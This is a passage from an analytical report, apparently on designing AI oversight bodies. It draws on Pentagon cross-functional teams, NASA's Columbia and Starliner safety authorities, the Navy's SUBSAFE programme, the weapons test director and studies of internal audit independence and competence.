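The Chief Management Officer's staff explained that nobody had budgeted for the team in fiscal 2019, so they had to put it on a list of unfunded needs and wait for the Pentagon's budget office to find the money. The same problem came back the next year, because the Deputy Secretary had decided who would pay for 2019 but not for later years. The team refused to sign an agreement needed to transfer the funds because it believed signing would make it responsible for its own funding in future. Its request for the fiscal 2021 budget was withdrawn because it was smaller than the requests the process normally reviews. By January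 2020 the Chief Management Officer was paying the team one quarter at a time, and the team had stopped considering new initiatives.

GAO surveyed the team's 13 members, and 12 answered. Most said the team had clear goals, open communication and a leader with the power to act. Fewer than half agreed that senior leaders gave it sufficient resources, treated it as a priority or supported its goals. That is five people at most, and members of a team short of resources may judge their superiors harshly. But their answers fit the rest of the team's history. The team was strong on the practices it controlled and weak on the one that depended on senior leaders.

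None of the officials in the dispute seems to have objected to the team's purpose. They disagreed about whose budget should bear a fairly small cost, and the team, which had no budget of its own, could not continue until they settled it. The Deputy Secretary backed the team when the question reached him, so q was high in that sense, but his support took months to arrive and covered one year. An oversight team that must borrow its staff, offices and money from other parts of the organisation can lose a season's work this way even if no one refuses to follow its standards.

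The team still finished the assessments of Russian and Chinese electronic warfare that Congress had ordered, and the department published a new spectrum strategy on 29 October 2020, more than 20 months after Congress's deadline for an updated one. In July 2021 Lloyd Austin, by then the Secretary, approved a plan to carry it out. In Breaking Defense's *Secretary Austin Approves Spectrum Superiority Strategy Implementation Plan* (2021), the team's deputy director, Brigadier General Darrin Leleux, said that the plan marked "a stark difference" from earlier efforts. Breaking Defense had reported that General John Hyten, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was leading the team as it developed the plan, so the team had a very senior sponsor.

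Potomac Officers Club's *DOD Issues Plan to Implement EMS Operations Superiority Strategy* reported that, under the same plan, oversight of the strategy would pass that autumn from the Joint Chiefs to the department's Chief Information Officer, who would lead the spectrum workforce and make sure the work had enough resources. The Department of Defense has since described the officer and the team as partners in carrying out the strategy. As with staff vetting, a permanent office took over much of what Congress had wanted a cross-functional team to do.

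### Nine teams to reform the business side

The Pentagon also had a larger group of nine teams, which came closer to telling units what to do. The Deputy Secretary set them up between October 2017 and January 2018 to reform business operations such as health care, property, computing and supply by replacing each service's separate arrangements with shared ones. GAO's *Defense Management* (January 2019) covers their first months.

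The teams followed GAO's practices in many ways. They mostly worked near one another, and their leaders typically met the Chief Management Officer or that officer's deputy every week. By September 2018 the teams were pursuing 135 initiatives, from cutting underused warehouse space to merging the shops the services run for their members, but 104 had not reached the implementation stage. The department had also missed its target of moving to shared services by the end of fiscal 2018.

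Much of the trouble was again money. The teams made nine requests for funding in fiscal 2018, and the Chief Management Officer's office could not pay for four of them. Just before one team was due to start four initiatives, its leader learned that there was no money for them. Officials estimated that all nine teams would need about $6.7 billion up to 2024, but had not identified a source for it. They had at first hoped to pay for new initiatives with the savings from earlier ones, but reforms of this kind often need investment before they save anything.

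The results deserve some leniency because GAO took its count less than a year after the Deputy Secretary had set up most of the teams, and some reforms were bound to be slow. Merging the shops, for instance, would need new legislation and the cooperation of every service. The Pentagon said its reforms had already brought benefits, including $1.61 billion from better purchasing, although officials were still working to document the teams' savings.

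The teams had to take every initiative through five gates, and a group chaired by the Deputy Secretary decided whether it could pass. The services' under secretaries sat in that group, so the units the teams wanted to reform had a voice in whether each proposal went forward. There are good reasons to check a proposal before imposing it on three services, but an AI oversight team usually wants the reverse arrangement, in which units need the team's approval. One senior official told GAO that progress depended partly on whether a team had enough support from the top to make changes that others disliked.

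For a while, these nine teams were most of the Pentagon's evidence that it was obeying section 911. In May 2018 the department's business plan described them as section 911 teams, but by October a draft of the organisational strategy stated that they were not. Their leaders reported to the Chief Management Officer, whereas the law requires them to report directly to the Secretary. The final strategy then gave the label to two existing task forces, one on infantry combat and the other on protecting critical technology. GAO found that their founding documents met only some of the law's requirements. The number of section 911 teams changed when the department relabelled teams as well as when the work itself changed, as Homeland Security's count of high-impact AI systems did.

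### After the audits

Congress had asked GAO for regular reports only until the end of 2019. The Chief Management Officer had been responsible for most of the section 911 work, but that post ended in January 2021 and those duties went to the Pentagon's Director of Administration and Management.

The new office finished much of the remaining work. In August 2022, more than five and a half years after Congress passed the law, it showed GAO that presidential appointees, team members and supervisors had received their training. In December 2022 it issued revised guidance that covered the practices missing from the earlier version, and GAO closed its 2018 recommendations as implemented.

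These closures show that the department did the paperwork and held the courses, but they do not measure whether units worked together better. Officials had cut specific steps towards a more collaborative culture from the strategy in 2019. In November 2021 the Pentagon sent GAO a list of such steps, one of which was publishing the strategy. The analysis of the teams' successes and failures would have been more informative. Congress had wanted it by February 2019, but contractors were still conducting surveys and interviews for it at the end of that year.

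### Teams that could decide

The Pentagon had earlier experience with teams that had the right to decide. In 1995 the Secretary of Defense ordered the use of *integrated product teams* throughout weapons buying. Before then, a new weapon typically passed from designers to cost analysts to testers to manufacturing engineers, and often went back when a later group found a problem. An integrated product team puts all these people together and makes them responsible for delivering the product.

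GAO's *Best Practices* (2001) compared product development at DaimlerChrysler, Hewlett-Packard and 3M with five weapons programmes, based on a detailed examination of 18 teams and interviews with over 100 people. The three companies and one weapons programme, a Marine Corps amphibious vehicle, had teams with both the expertise and the authority to make decisions, and were meeting their goals. The other four programmes were late, over budget or technically troubled, and their teams lacked either the expertise or the authority.

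One decision on the amphibious vehicle shows the difference. The specification required the gun's targeting system to stay accurately calibrated for several days, which would have been expensive. The gun users' representative on the team pointed out that crews recalibrated it every day before a mission anyway. The team consulted the group that had set the requirement and reduced it to one day. This took a week. Officials estimated that it would have taken six months under the old system, because the proposal would have had to go through the contractor's headquarters and several government offices.

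That six-month figure is a guess about something that did not happen, but a similar delay did occur in another programme. A contractor found that its system could not meet a performance requirement without becoming heavier, which meant more vehicles to carry it. The government team had no power to change the requirement, so it consulted six other teams, the programme's managers, the contractor and three services, some of them more than once. The decision to accept the weight took six months.

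The 12 teams that GAO studied in the four troubled programmes were integrated product teams mostly in name. Seven had no responsibility for delivering anything, and the other five lacked people from essential fields, such as testing or cost. Over half of the Pentagon team members interviewed said the policy had changed little in their programmes. GAO recommended reserving the name for teams with real responsibility. The Pentagon agreed only in part, because the name was already widely used and, it said, had helped other teams too.

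Team members' careers also depended on their home units. Nearly 80 per cent of the Pentagon members said superiors in their home organisations still appraised them, and most did not know whether their team leader had any say. Katz and Allen had found a similar imbalance in matrix organisations. At 3M and Hewlett-Packard, team leaders either wrote the appraisals or contributed heavily to them. At DaimlerChrysler, where some employees had resisted the new teams, managers began to ask team colleagues as well as supervisors for their views of each person.

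GAO's comparison can't establish that the teams caused the good results. GAO chose companies already known for succeeding with such teams, and chose weapons programmes partly because they were doing well or badly. It acknowledged that cause and effect were hard to separate. The troubled programmes also had unrealistic goals from the start, and about half of the team members said that cost, schedule and requirements were all outside their control. GAO studied the amphibious vehicle while that programme was doing well, but the vehicle later became expensive and unreliable, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2011.

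The more serious limit on applying these cases to AI oversight is that the teams did well at deciding what to relax or postpone. The gun team relaxed a requirement, and a 3M team developing a dental material chose to sell a simpler version first and a more advanced one later. Both were sensible choices, and the authority to decide quickly helped. But a product team that can relax a calibration rule in a week could drop a safety test just as fast if nobody outside the team had to agree. Even the gun team had to consult the group that set the original requirement. The lesson for an AI oversight team may be to include someone who knows how the product is used when writing a standard, so that units have fewer pointless requirements to evade.

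### When the Secretary is behind a team

The most encouraging evidence comes from a 2017 study by the Pentagon's management office of four earlier cross-functional teams, all from 2007 or later. The Secretary had endorsed all four in public, put them ahead of other programmes, met with them regularly and approved unusual ways of funding them to speed up their work. The spectrum team, by contrast, had waited months for one deputy's order. The office concluded that such teams need a great deal of attention from senior leaders. It could not show what happens without that attention, because the Secretary had supported every team it studied.

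Few teams can get this kind of backing. An early draft of the Pentagon's strategy reserved cross-functional teams for the Secretary's highest priorities because they would need so much of the leadership's time. Relying on leaders' attention may work for a task force with an urgent goal and an end date. But a team that sets standards for AI testing has to remain effective for years, even when nothing is urgent and the Secretary who founded it has left.

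Other promising examples also had conditions that an overseer may lack. The Army set up eight cross-functional teams of its own to work on its modernisation priorities, but these operated within one service, whose leaders could settle disputes. Lamb has studied Joint Interagency Task Force South in Florida, where the armed forces, the Coast Guard and law-enforcement agencies work together to find drug smugglers. These agencies have different bosses, but they all want to catch smugglers, and none is asked to delay its own project because another has found fault with it.

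The same is true of most of the teams in this record. The spectrum team looked for gaps and drafted a strategy, and the integrated product teams built things. We can learn a good deal from their difficulties about the money, staff and senior attention that any cross-cutting team needs, but much less about what happens when a team tells a powerful unit that its work isn't good enough.

GAO did describe one attempt to make units give up some control. The Pentagon had tried to manage its purchases of contracted services centrally, by type, instead of leaving them to each command. The effort failed, partly because commanders were reluctant to lose their say over which services they needed and how to get them. GAO had earlier cautioned that a single top-down approach might not suit every part of the department.

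## What lets a safety authority stop a launch, a submarine or a weapon?

NASA's safety engineers, the US Navy's submarine inspectors and the Pentagon's weapons testers regularly have to tell powerful units that their work isn't good enough, which most of the Pentagon's cross-functional teams never had to do. People can die if these overseers fail. Whether they succeed depends a good deal on who pays them, who holds the data, who can stop the work and who hears an appeal.

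### Safety staff on the programme's budget

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and breached the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives NASA's organisation as much weight as the foam in explaining the accident.

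NASA had many safety offices, but the shuttle programme organised its own safety work. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA set up an Office of Safety and Mission Assurance at headquarters. On paper the office could stop a launch, because it signed a certificate of flight readiness before each one, but headquarters mostly set policy. The shuttle programme paid NASA's field centres for safety staff, so its budget determined how much checking it received, and the people who checked the shuttle depended on the programme for their jobs.

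One manager in Houston headed the local safety division for the shuttle, advised the shuttle programme on safety and represented headquarters at critical points. Before each launch, the same manager ran a review for headquarters that was supposed to be independent but covered the manager's own work.

The safety staff also lacked analysts. The board wrote that the staff could either rubber-stamp the programme's engineering or argue in a committee where the other side "almost always has more information and analytic capability". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had some formal authority but very little real authority. The programme's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. Of these, 3,233 had waivers, and more than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

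The shuttle's designers had not expected foam to hit the vehicle. But foam came off the same part of the tank on about 10 per cent of the flights for which there is visible evidence, and each safe landing made managers more confident that the foam was harmless. After a strike in October 2002, they classed the foam loss as an "action" item instead of an in-flight anomaly and launched the next mission. During Columbia's flight, the manager who chaired the mission meetings asked for the reasons behind that launch and called them "lousy" in an email.

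Engineers wanted pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit. Programme managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the images that could have shown one. They relied on a computer model designed for objects about 400 times smaller than the foam that had hit the wing. The accident investigation board argued that an organisation doing dangerous work should have to prove its operations are safe, and that "NASA inverted this burden of proof". Safety staff were largely silent in the meetings about the foam strike. Yet *The Accidentʼs Organizational Causes*, a chapter of the board's report, recounts that NASA's first briefings to the board had described an agency where any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem".

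The board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would write the technical standards, have sole power to waive them, decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said board member Stephen Turcotte, quoted by Graham Warwick in FlightGlobal. The Challenger inquiry had already asked for a more independent safety organisation, and in 1990 GAO had urged NASA to centralise its safety funding.

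An independent authority might have missed the danger from the foam too. The board had the benefit of hindsight, and it found that the programme was "extremely aggressive" in reducing most other threats. The board's case for such an authority is strongest on testing. After the accident, the board tested how well the wing panels withstood a foam strike, and safety experts with their own money and authority could have run the same test beforehand.

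### Three offices that can each say no

*Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a seminar for NASA engineers, describes the board's recommendation as a call for something similar to SUBSAFE, the Navy's existing submarine safety programme.

SUBSAFE began with the loss of the submarine Thresher, which sank on a deep test dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people aboard. In the Navy's best account, which Sullivan (2003) gave Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, a pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the system that should have brought the submarine to the surface.

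During Thresher's last stay in the shipyard, inspectors used a new ultrasonic method to test 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints, on condition that they did not delay the vessel. They found 14 per cent of these substandard, which implies that the whole submarine might have had more than 400 substandard joints. The inspectors did not find out how far the problem went because the schedule took priority.

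The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later and gave it a narrow purpose, which is to keep water out of a submarine and get it back to the surface if water comes in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Three offices at the Naval Sea Systems Command share the work:

| Office | Job |
| --- | --- |
| Submarine programme manager | Runs construction or maintenance, including cost and schedule, and must comply with the standards |
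| Technical authority | Writes the standards and decides whether to allow a departure from them |
| Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office | Manages SUBSAFE and audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work |

Before a new or overhauled submarine goes on sea trials, the programme manager presents a file of evidence to a senior certifying official, with the other two offices attending. Any of the three can stop the process until someone resolves the issue. Eccles calls this a "balanced separation of authorities" in a presentation on SUBSAFE. A second review follows the trials.

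The file has to contain what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as weld forms and pressure-test records signed by the people who did the work. Without it, Sullivan told Congress, the Navy cannot certify a submarine, even if the workers are skilled and their work is sound. The overseer therefore doesn't have to win an argument to stop a submarine. A missing record stops it by default, and the programme manager bears the delay until the record is found. The uninformed boss in Aghion and Tirole's model gains power in the same way, by refusing every project until the subordinate has ruled out the dangerous ones.

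Auditors then check whether the paperwork matches the submarine. Certification audits examine a sample of the work on one vessel, while functional audits examine whether a shipyard, an engineering office or headquarters follows the rules. Schaffer's paper *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture* reports that the contractor, the government's local overseer and headquarters each do their own checks, so an error has to get past several organisations.

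The certifying official, who hears disagreements, is for a new submarine the executive in charge of submarine programmes, who also wants it delivered. But that official can't rewrite the standard, because the Navy's ship design directorate has final authority over technical requirements. Sullivan said that the technical authority and the audit office are each organisationally independent of the programme managers, but did not say whose budget pays for them.

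### How much does the loss record prove?

The Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. By October 2003, when Sullivan testified, it had never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. Its only loss in the forty years since the program began was Scorpion, which was not certified and sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

Luck is a poor explanation for a drop that large. Suppose losses occur independently at a constant rate, and m is the number we would expect in forty years. The chance of seeing one loss or none is then e^(−m) × (1 + m). The table shows this chance for the old loss rate and for two lower rates, which I have chosen for illustration:

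| Loss rate without SUBSAFE | Expected losses in 40 years | Chance of one or none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One every 3 years, as in 1915–1963 | 13.3 | 0.002% |
| One every 6 years | 6.7 | 1% |
| One every 12 years | 3.3 | 15% |

The record is strong evidence that submarines became safer but weaker evidence that SUBSAFE was the cause. The earlier period includes two world wars and many primitive boats, and the loss rate may already have been falling by 1963. Designs, training and rescue from flooding could all have improved without three separate offices. Sullivan also said that SUBSAFE would probably not have prevented whatever sank Scorpion. If so, a fair comparison would leave out earlier losses from causes that SUBSAFE doesn't address, but he did not say how many of the sixteen had such causes.

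The safety and quality office became an independent organisation only in September 1985, so the Navy lost no certified submarines for more than half of the forty years without that independence. Audits and written standards had existed since 1963 and might deserve more of the credit.

The Navy strengthened the office because reviews in the mid-1980s found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success", and staff were starting to treat standards as goals. No certified submarine sank in those years, so the loss record did not reveal the decline. The auditors still noticed it, which is perhaps the best evidence in SUBSAFE's favour. An overseer trying to prevent rare disasters needs some measure, such as audits, of whether people are following the rules.

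Some of SUBSAFE's strengths would also be hard to copy. It covers one kind of product, in a military organisation where people are used to following technical rules. Staff listen every year to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. Many of the designers and senior managers go on the sea trials, so someone who lets a bad joint through may be aboard when it fails. This makes L in the compliance condition about as high as it can be.

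### What NASA built instead

After the Columbia report, NASA first copied the Navy by proposing "warrant holders", named experts with authority over a technical field, whose power and funding would be independent of the programmes. Hyde and colleagues, who worked at Goddard Space Flight Center, report that NASA later moved away from this system towards the one Goddard already used. Engineering and safety now have their own chains of command, parallel to the programme's, with separate funding and appeal routes.

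At Goddard, a project's lead systems engineer usually acts as its engineering technical authority. The engineer knows the project thoroughly and can get data easily, but works every day with the people whose decisions he or she may have to oppose.

NASA's governance handbook (NASA 2020, revised December 2023) sets out the current rules. Technical authorities, which NASA funds independently of the programmes, judge requests for waivers from their standards. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can file a "formal dissent" and appeal as far as the Administrator. But the programme manager remains ultimately responsible for safety. The engineering and safety authorities also receive their power through the associate administrator, who reviews whether programmes are keeping to their plans. The board had wanted the authorities to be more independent of schedule and cost.

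A right of appeal also works only if people use it. Hyde and colleagues describe a problem they call "churn", which most often arises when a programme has accepted a risk and engineers keep objecting, but nobody files a formal dissent to force a decision. Part of the reason may be that, as Stuckenbruck warns, frequent appeals make a manager look ineffective.

The crewed test flight of Boeing's Starliner in June 2024 strained the new arrangements. As Starliner approached the International Space Station, five thrusters failed and the spacecraft could no longer move forward. The team recovered four of them, and the two astronauts docked safely. NASA then spent weeks deciding whether the astronauts could return in Starliner. It brought the spacecraft back empty in September, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX vehicle in March 2025.

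NASA's independent investigation team interviewed 66 people about how the organisation had behaved, and NASA published the team's 312-page report in February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) describes the report in detail. Some interviewees felt that NASA's engineers had to show Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Columbia board had criticised the same reversal 23 years earlier. Others thought that leaders in NASA's commercial crew programme and at Boeing were lobbying for the spacecraft. One said that opposing them was like "pushing a rock uphill". Roberto (2026), who had earlier co-written an analysis of Columbia, thought many of the same challenges had led to Starliner's problems.

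The investigators traced part of this to the programme's goals. NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts, and Starliner was to be the second. NASA has since acknowledged that this aim influenced engineering and operational decisions. Schedule pressure was also constant. For 41 months of the five years before the flight, the programme was within six months of a planned launch, so almost any extra test would have seemed to threaten the launch date.

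NASA's overseers also depended on a contractor, Boeing, for data, and even an independent engineer inside NASA can do little without the useful evidence. The investigators named NASA's initial "hands-off approach" to the spacecraft as a root cause because it left the agency with too little knowledge to accept Starliner as a service. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body that Congress created in 1968, reached a similar view. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* quotes the panel's finding that the "services contract" mentality sometimes conflicted with NASA's own responsibility for managing risk.

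NASA did not declare a mishap during Starliner's flight, and the panel said this left staff unsure who had the authority to decide how the crew should return. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, only about 20 months after the thrusters failed. The Columbia board had wanted the technical authority it proposed to decide what counted as an anomaly, partly because shuttle managers had kept downgrading the foam problem.

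Still, the cautious side won, whereas the shuttle engineers never got the pictures they wanted. NASA chose the return that was safer for the crew, despite its interest in the programme. On the empty flight home, another thruster failed and left no backup for one control axis. The investigation shows that dissent was hard and exhausting, but not that the system of technical authority was useless.

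The panel's 2025 annual report called for technical authority to have independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programmes, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). Resources may be the hardest to keep. SpaceQ reported that NASA's workforce would fall to roughly 15,000 by the end of 2026, its smallest since 1960, and the panel worried about losing experienced engineers. In response to the Starliner report, Administrator Jared Isaacman promised to rebuild in-house expertise by turning some contractor posts into civil service jobs, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*. Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (June 2026) reported that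 Starliner's next flight, without a crew, still had no date and could be up to a year away.

### Weapons testers with a line to Congress

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of weapons in realistic conditions. The Director's independence comes from a statute, so a military service cannot remove it by reorganising. Under the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the President appoints the Director with the Senate's consent and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for removing a Director. The Director can speak directly to the Secretary of Defense, is independent of the officials who buy weapons and has no responsibility for the earlier tests that help engineers develop them.

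The services mostly run the operational tests themselves, but they must promptly report the results, admit the Director's observers and, under the U.S. Code, give the Director access to "all records and data" in the department. No NASA safety official had such a right over the shuttle programme in 2003. The Director also reports to Congress every year by 31 January, which makes it hard for a service to keep a bad result within the department.

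The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* also bars a major weapon from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. However, if the department decides to use a weapon or spend procurement money on it before the full-production decision, the Director must report as soon as possible but cannot forbid it.

A programme can also buy many weapons while production is still officially "low-rate". The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 fighter only in March 2024, when Lockheed Martin had already delivered more than 900 of them. Testing had run years late, and pausing production to wait for it would have been expensive. But by the time of the approval, a bad test result could not have prevented most of the cost. A unit has more freedom while it stays in a category where the strict rule does not yet apply,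 as with the pilot projects that OMB exempts from its AI rules.

Funding works differently for weapons than it did for the shuttle. The U.S. Code makes each weapon programme pay for its own operational tests, which resembles the arrangement the Columbia board condemned, but the programme does not pay the Director's staff. The Director also decides how many units of a major weapon the programme must buy for testing, so the programme can't easily shrink the test by offering less money.

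Congress has given the services two ways to respond to the Director's findings. Under the 2020 defence act, the Director must ask the service secretaries for comments to include in the annual report, but may publish without them if they are late, according to Wifcon's *Modification of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation Report*. The secretaries may also send Congress their own reports within 45 days. A service can therefore dispute a finding in public, where others can weigh its reasons, but has no right to delay the finding. An AI oversight team could easily adopt the same rule.

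The arrangements compare as follows:

| | Shuttle safety staff, 2003 | NASA technical authority | SUBSAFE | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | The shuttle programme | NASA, separately from the programmes | The Navy; the budget line is unclear | The department pays the office; each programme pays for its tests |
| Who holds the data | The programme | The project and its contractors | Shipyards keep records that auditors inspect | The services, with a legal right of access for the Director |
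| Who can stop work | Headquarters, by refusing to sign, but with little analysis of its own | The authority can refuse a waiver or take a dispute higher | Any of the three offices | The law bars full production before testing; the Director has no veto |
| Who hears appeals | The programme decided most disputes itself | Each level up to the Administrator | The certifying official, within fixed standards | The Secretary, with Congress informed |

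In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, cut the Director's office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found functions that were redundant, non-essential or not required by law, and that slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The argument about redundancy had some merit, since each service has its own agency to run operational tests and those agencies remained. But they belong to the services whose weapons they test, and the office exists to check them. The cut left the Director's legal powers intact, including access to every record, while halving the staff who could read the records or watch a test. The law says the Director must have enough staff to do the job, but it does not specify a number. The Secretary decided how many were enough, and is also responsible for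 getting new weapons to the services quickly.

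## Does independence make internal auditors more effective?

In 2025 the Pentagon's weapons testers kept their legal independence but lost about half their staff. We can't tell from one office whether independence or staffing matters more. Internal auditors are easier to study because researchers can compare hundreds of companies that have them. These auditors check controls, which are routines that guard against error or abuse, such as a rule that two people must approve every large payment.

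### From plan to follow-up

The profession's rulebook, the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), covers each step of an audit. It took effect on 9 January 2025, according to Risk & Compliance's *The IIA Celebrates the Effective Date of the Global Internal Audit Standards* (2025).

The chief audit executive, who runs the department, draws up a plan of what to audit, and the board approves it. Suppose the plan includes the payments rule. The auditors tell the payments managers about the audit, assess the risks and settle the scope. They also choose the criteria, in this case that every payment above a set sum has two approvals. Then they go through the records, decide how serious each gap is and document the evidence. Their report includes recommendations or an action plan, and they later confirm that managers have carried these out.

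Internal auditors cannot stop a payment at any point in this sequence, whereas each of SUBSAFE's three offices can halt a submarine. If managers accept a risk that the chief audit executive thinks is too high, the remedy is to tell senior management and then the board. In the compliance condition, an audit mostly raises p, the chance of detection, and the board has to supply q, the backing.

Following up on audit findings is easy to neglect, and there is some evidence that it matters. *The impact of internal audit function characteristics on internal control quality* (2018) used data from 59 chief audit executives at listed companies in Tunisia. Companies had better internal controls where the audit department was more competent and where it had a process for following up its findings. The sample is small, and companies with good controls may already be better at following things up.

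### Two bosses by design

Internal auditors work for the managers whose controls they check, so the profession gives the chief audit executive two bosses. The executive reports *functionally* to the board, which means that the board decides what the department is for and protects it. For daily matters the executive reports *administratively* to a manager, ideally the chief executive. The IIA divides the powers as follows:

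| Matter | The board | Senior management |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring and removing the chief audit executive | Authorises the decision | Gives its views |
| The executive's appraisal and pay | Gives its views | Decides, after asking the board |
| Audit plan and budget | Approves them | Discusses them |
| Access to records, staff and sites | Works with management to keep it unrestricted | Makes sure that units provide it |

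The board's influence over the chief audit executive is weakest on pay, so the executive still reports partly to management. Katz and Allen would probably have called some of these arrangements a "paper matrix".

The standards also list warning signs. One is a chief audit executive who reports to the chief financial officer and audits the treasury, which that officer runs. Others are managers who hand over information late, press auditors to change a finding, or cut the audit department's budget until it can't do its job. If the chief audit executive temporarily takes on other work, such as running a compliance programme, an independent third party must oversee any audit of that work during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards.

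But the standards have little power over boards. BDO's *Global Internal Audit Standards 2024* explains that an earlier draft specified responsibilities for the board, but the final version replaced them with "essential conditions" because auditors cannot control what a board does. If a company doesn't meet these conditions, the chief audit executive must document how its structure limits independence. This creates a record, much as OMB's waiver rule does for federal AI, but the record has an effect only if someone with power over the board reads it and acts on it.

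Who internal auditors report to affects outsiders' trust. *The effects of internal audit role and reporting relationships on investor perceptions* describes an experiment with 84 business students. The students considered a company's disclosures more credible when its internal auditors reported to the board's audit committee and the chief executive than when they reported only to the chief financial officer. They were judging a description, so the experiment did not test whether such auditors catch more problems.

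### Skill or independence?

Researchers can rarely observe what an internal auditor prevented, so most look for signs of problems in the company's accounts, especially *earnings management*. This is when executives use accounting choices or the timing of business decisions to make profits look better. A common measure is *abnormal accruals*. Accruals are income and costs that a company records before or after the cash moves, and they are abnormal if the company's ordinary business doesn't explain them. Abnormal accruals are a rough sign of manipulation, but they don't prove it.

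*Internal Audit Quality and Earnings Management* (Prawitt, Smith and Wood, 2009), an influential early study, used data from 2000 to 2005. It gave each audit department a single score by adding up several characteristics of competence and independence with equal weight. A later paper on the same question describes its evidence as mixed.

In *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?*, Ege (2013) combined private survey data from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) with public records of alleged fraud, bribery and misleading disclosure by senior executives. The records came from government enforcement actions and settled shareholder lawsuits. His sample had 1,398 yearly observations of 617 companies between 2000 and 2009.

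Companies with better audit departments had less misconduct, even after Ege accounted for the quality of their boards, audit committees and external auditors. The average chance of misconduct was 9.9 per cent. It was about 2.3 percentage points lower at a company whose audit quality was one standard deviation above the mean, which is roughly where the top sixth begins. The journal version, Ege (2015), reports that the link held in further checks, including one for the quality of the company's internal controls.

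Ege then split quality into competence and objectivity, the auditing profession's word for judgement free of bias. Only competence was significantly associated with less misconduct. Companies caught in misconduct had less competent auditors than similar companies during the years of misconduct. Afterwards they hired more experienced and better certified auditors, but they did not increase objectivity any more than the other companies did.

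These results can't establish that good auditors deter executive misconduct. An honest chief executive might both avoid fraud and pay for a strong audit department. Ege also counted only misconduct that came to light. Skilled auditors might expose more misconduct, which would make them look less effective than they are, or help a company deal with it quietly, which would make them look more effective.

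The finding on objectivity could also come from the way researchers measure it. Ege's data recorded whether the department reported to the audit committee. But in *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2016), Abbott and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 96 per cent of chief internal auditors agreed that they reported to the committee. If nearly every company reports the same arrangement, it can't explain why some have more fraud than others. Abbott and colleagues suggest that the formal reporting line may be largely ceremonial.

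They measured influence instead, surveying 189 chief internal auditors at companies on the Fortune 1000 list of the largest American companies for the 2009 financial year. They compared the audit committee's influence over the department with management's across several kinds of oversight. They measured competence by the average hourly cost of the department's budgeted staff. They then tested whether influence, competence, or the combination of the two was associated with better financial reporting.

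More competence went with better reporting only if the auditors were also independent, and vice versa. Abbott and colleagues based this test on Linda DeAngelo's 1981 theory of external auditing, which holds that an audit is useful if the auditor can find a misstatement and is willing to insist on correcting it.

This theory implies that p in the compliance condition is really two probabilities multiplied together. Let d be the chance that the auditors find a shortfall and r the chance that they report it to someone who can act. Then p = d × r. The table applies the numbers from the earlier example (g = 10 days, L = 40 days and q = 0.8) to four audit teams, with invented values for d and r:

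| Audit team | d | r | d + r | p = d × r | Expected cost of the shortcut | Does the unit run the test? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skilled but timid | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.24 | 7.7 days | No |
| Perfectly skilled but timid | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.30 | 9.6 days | No |
| Fearless but unskilled | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.30 | 9.6 days | No |
| Fairly good at both | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.36 | 11.5 days | Yes |

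Prawitt and colleagues added skill and independence together. Their method would rank the last team below the second and third, although only the last team secures compliance. This may be one reason their results were mixed.

Abbott and colleagues' evidence is still an association from a single year. That year was unusual because audit departments spent much of their time testing controls over financial reporting. A high hourly cost may also partly reflect a rich company or an expensive city.

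Studies from other countries broadly support the importance of competence. *Internal audit quality and earnings management* (Ismael and Kamel, 2021) used 115 replies to a postal questionnaire sent to heads of internal audit at listed British companies outside finance. Competence reduced profit-inflating earnings management more than independence did. A Malaysian study, *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality*, is an exception. In its first analysis, companies with better internal audit had more abnormal accruals, although further analysis suggested that outsourcing and political ties affected the relationship.

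The effect of independence is clearer when researchers look at who actually has influence. *CEO involvement in selecting CAE, internal audit competency and independence* found high-quality financial reporting only where the chief executive had no part in appointing the head of internal audit. The IIA's standards allow management to give its views on that appointment, which may be more involvement than this result supports. But chief executives who want a say in the appointment may also differ from others in ways that affect financial reporting.

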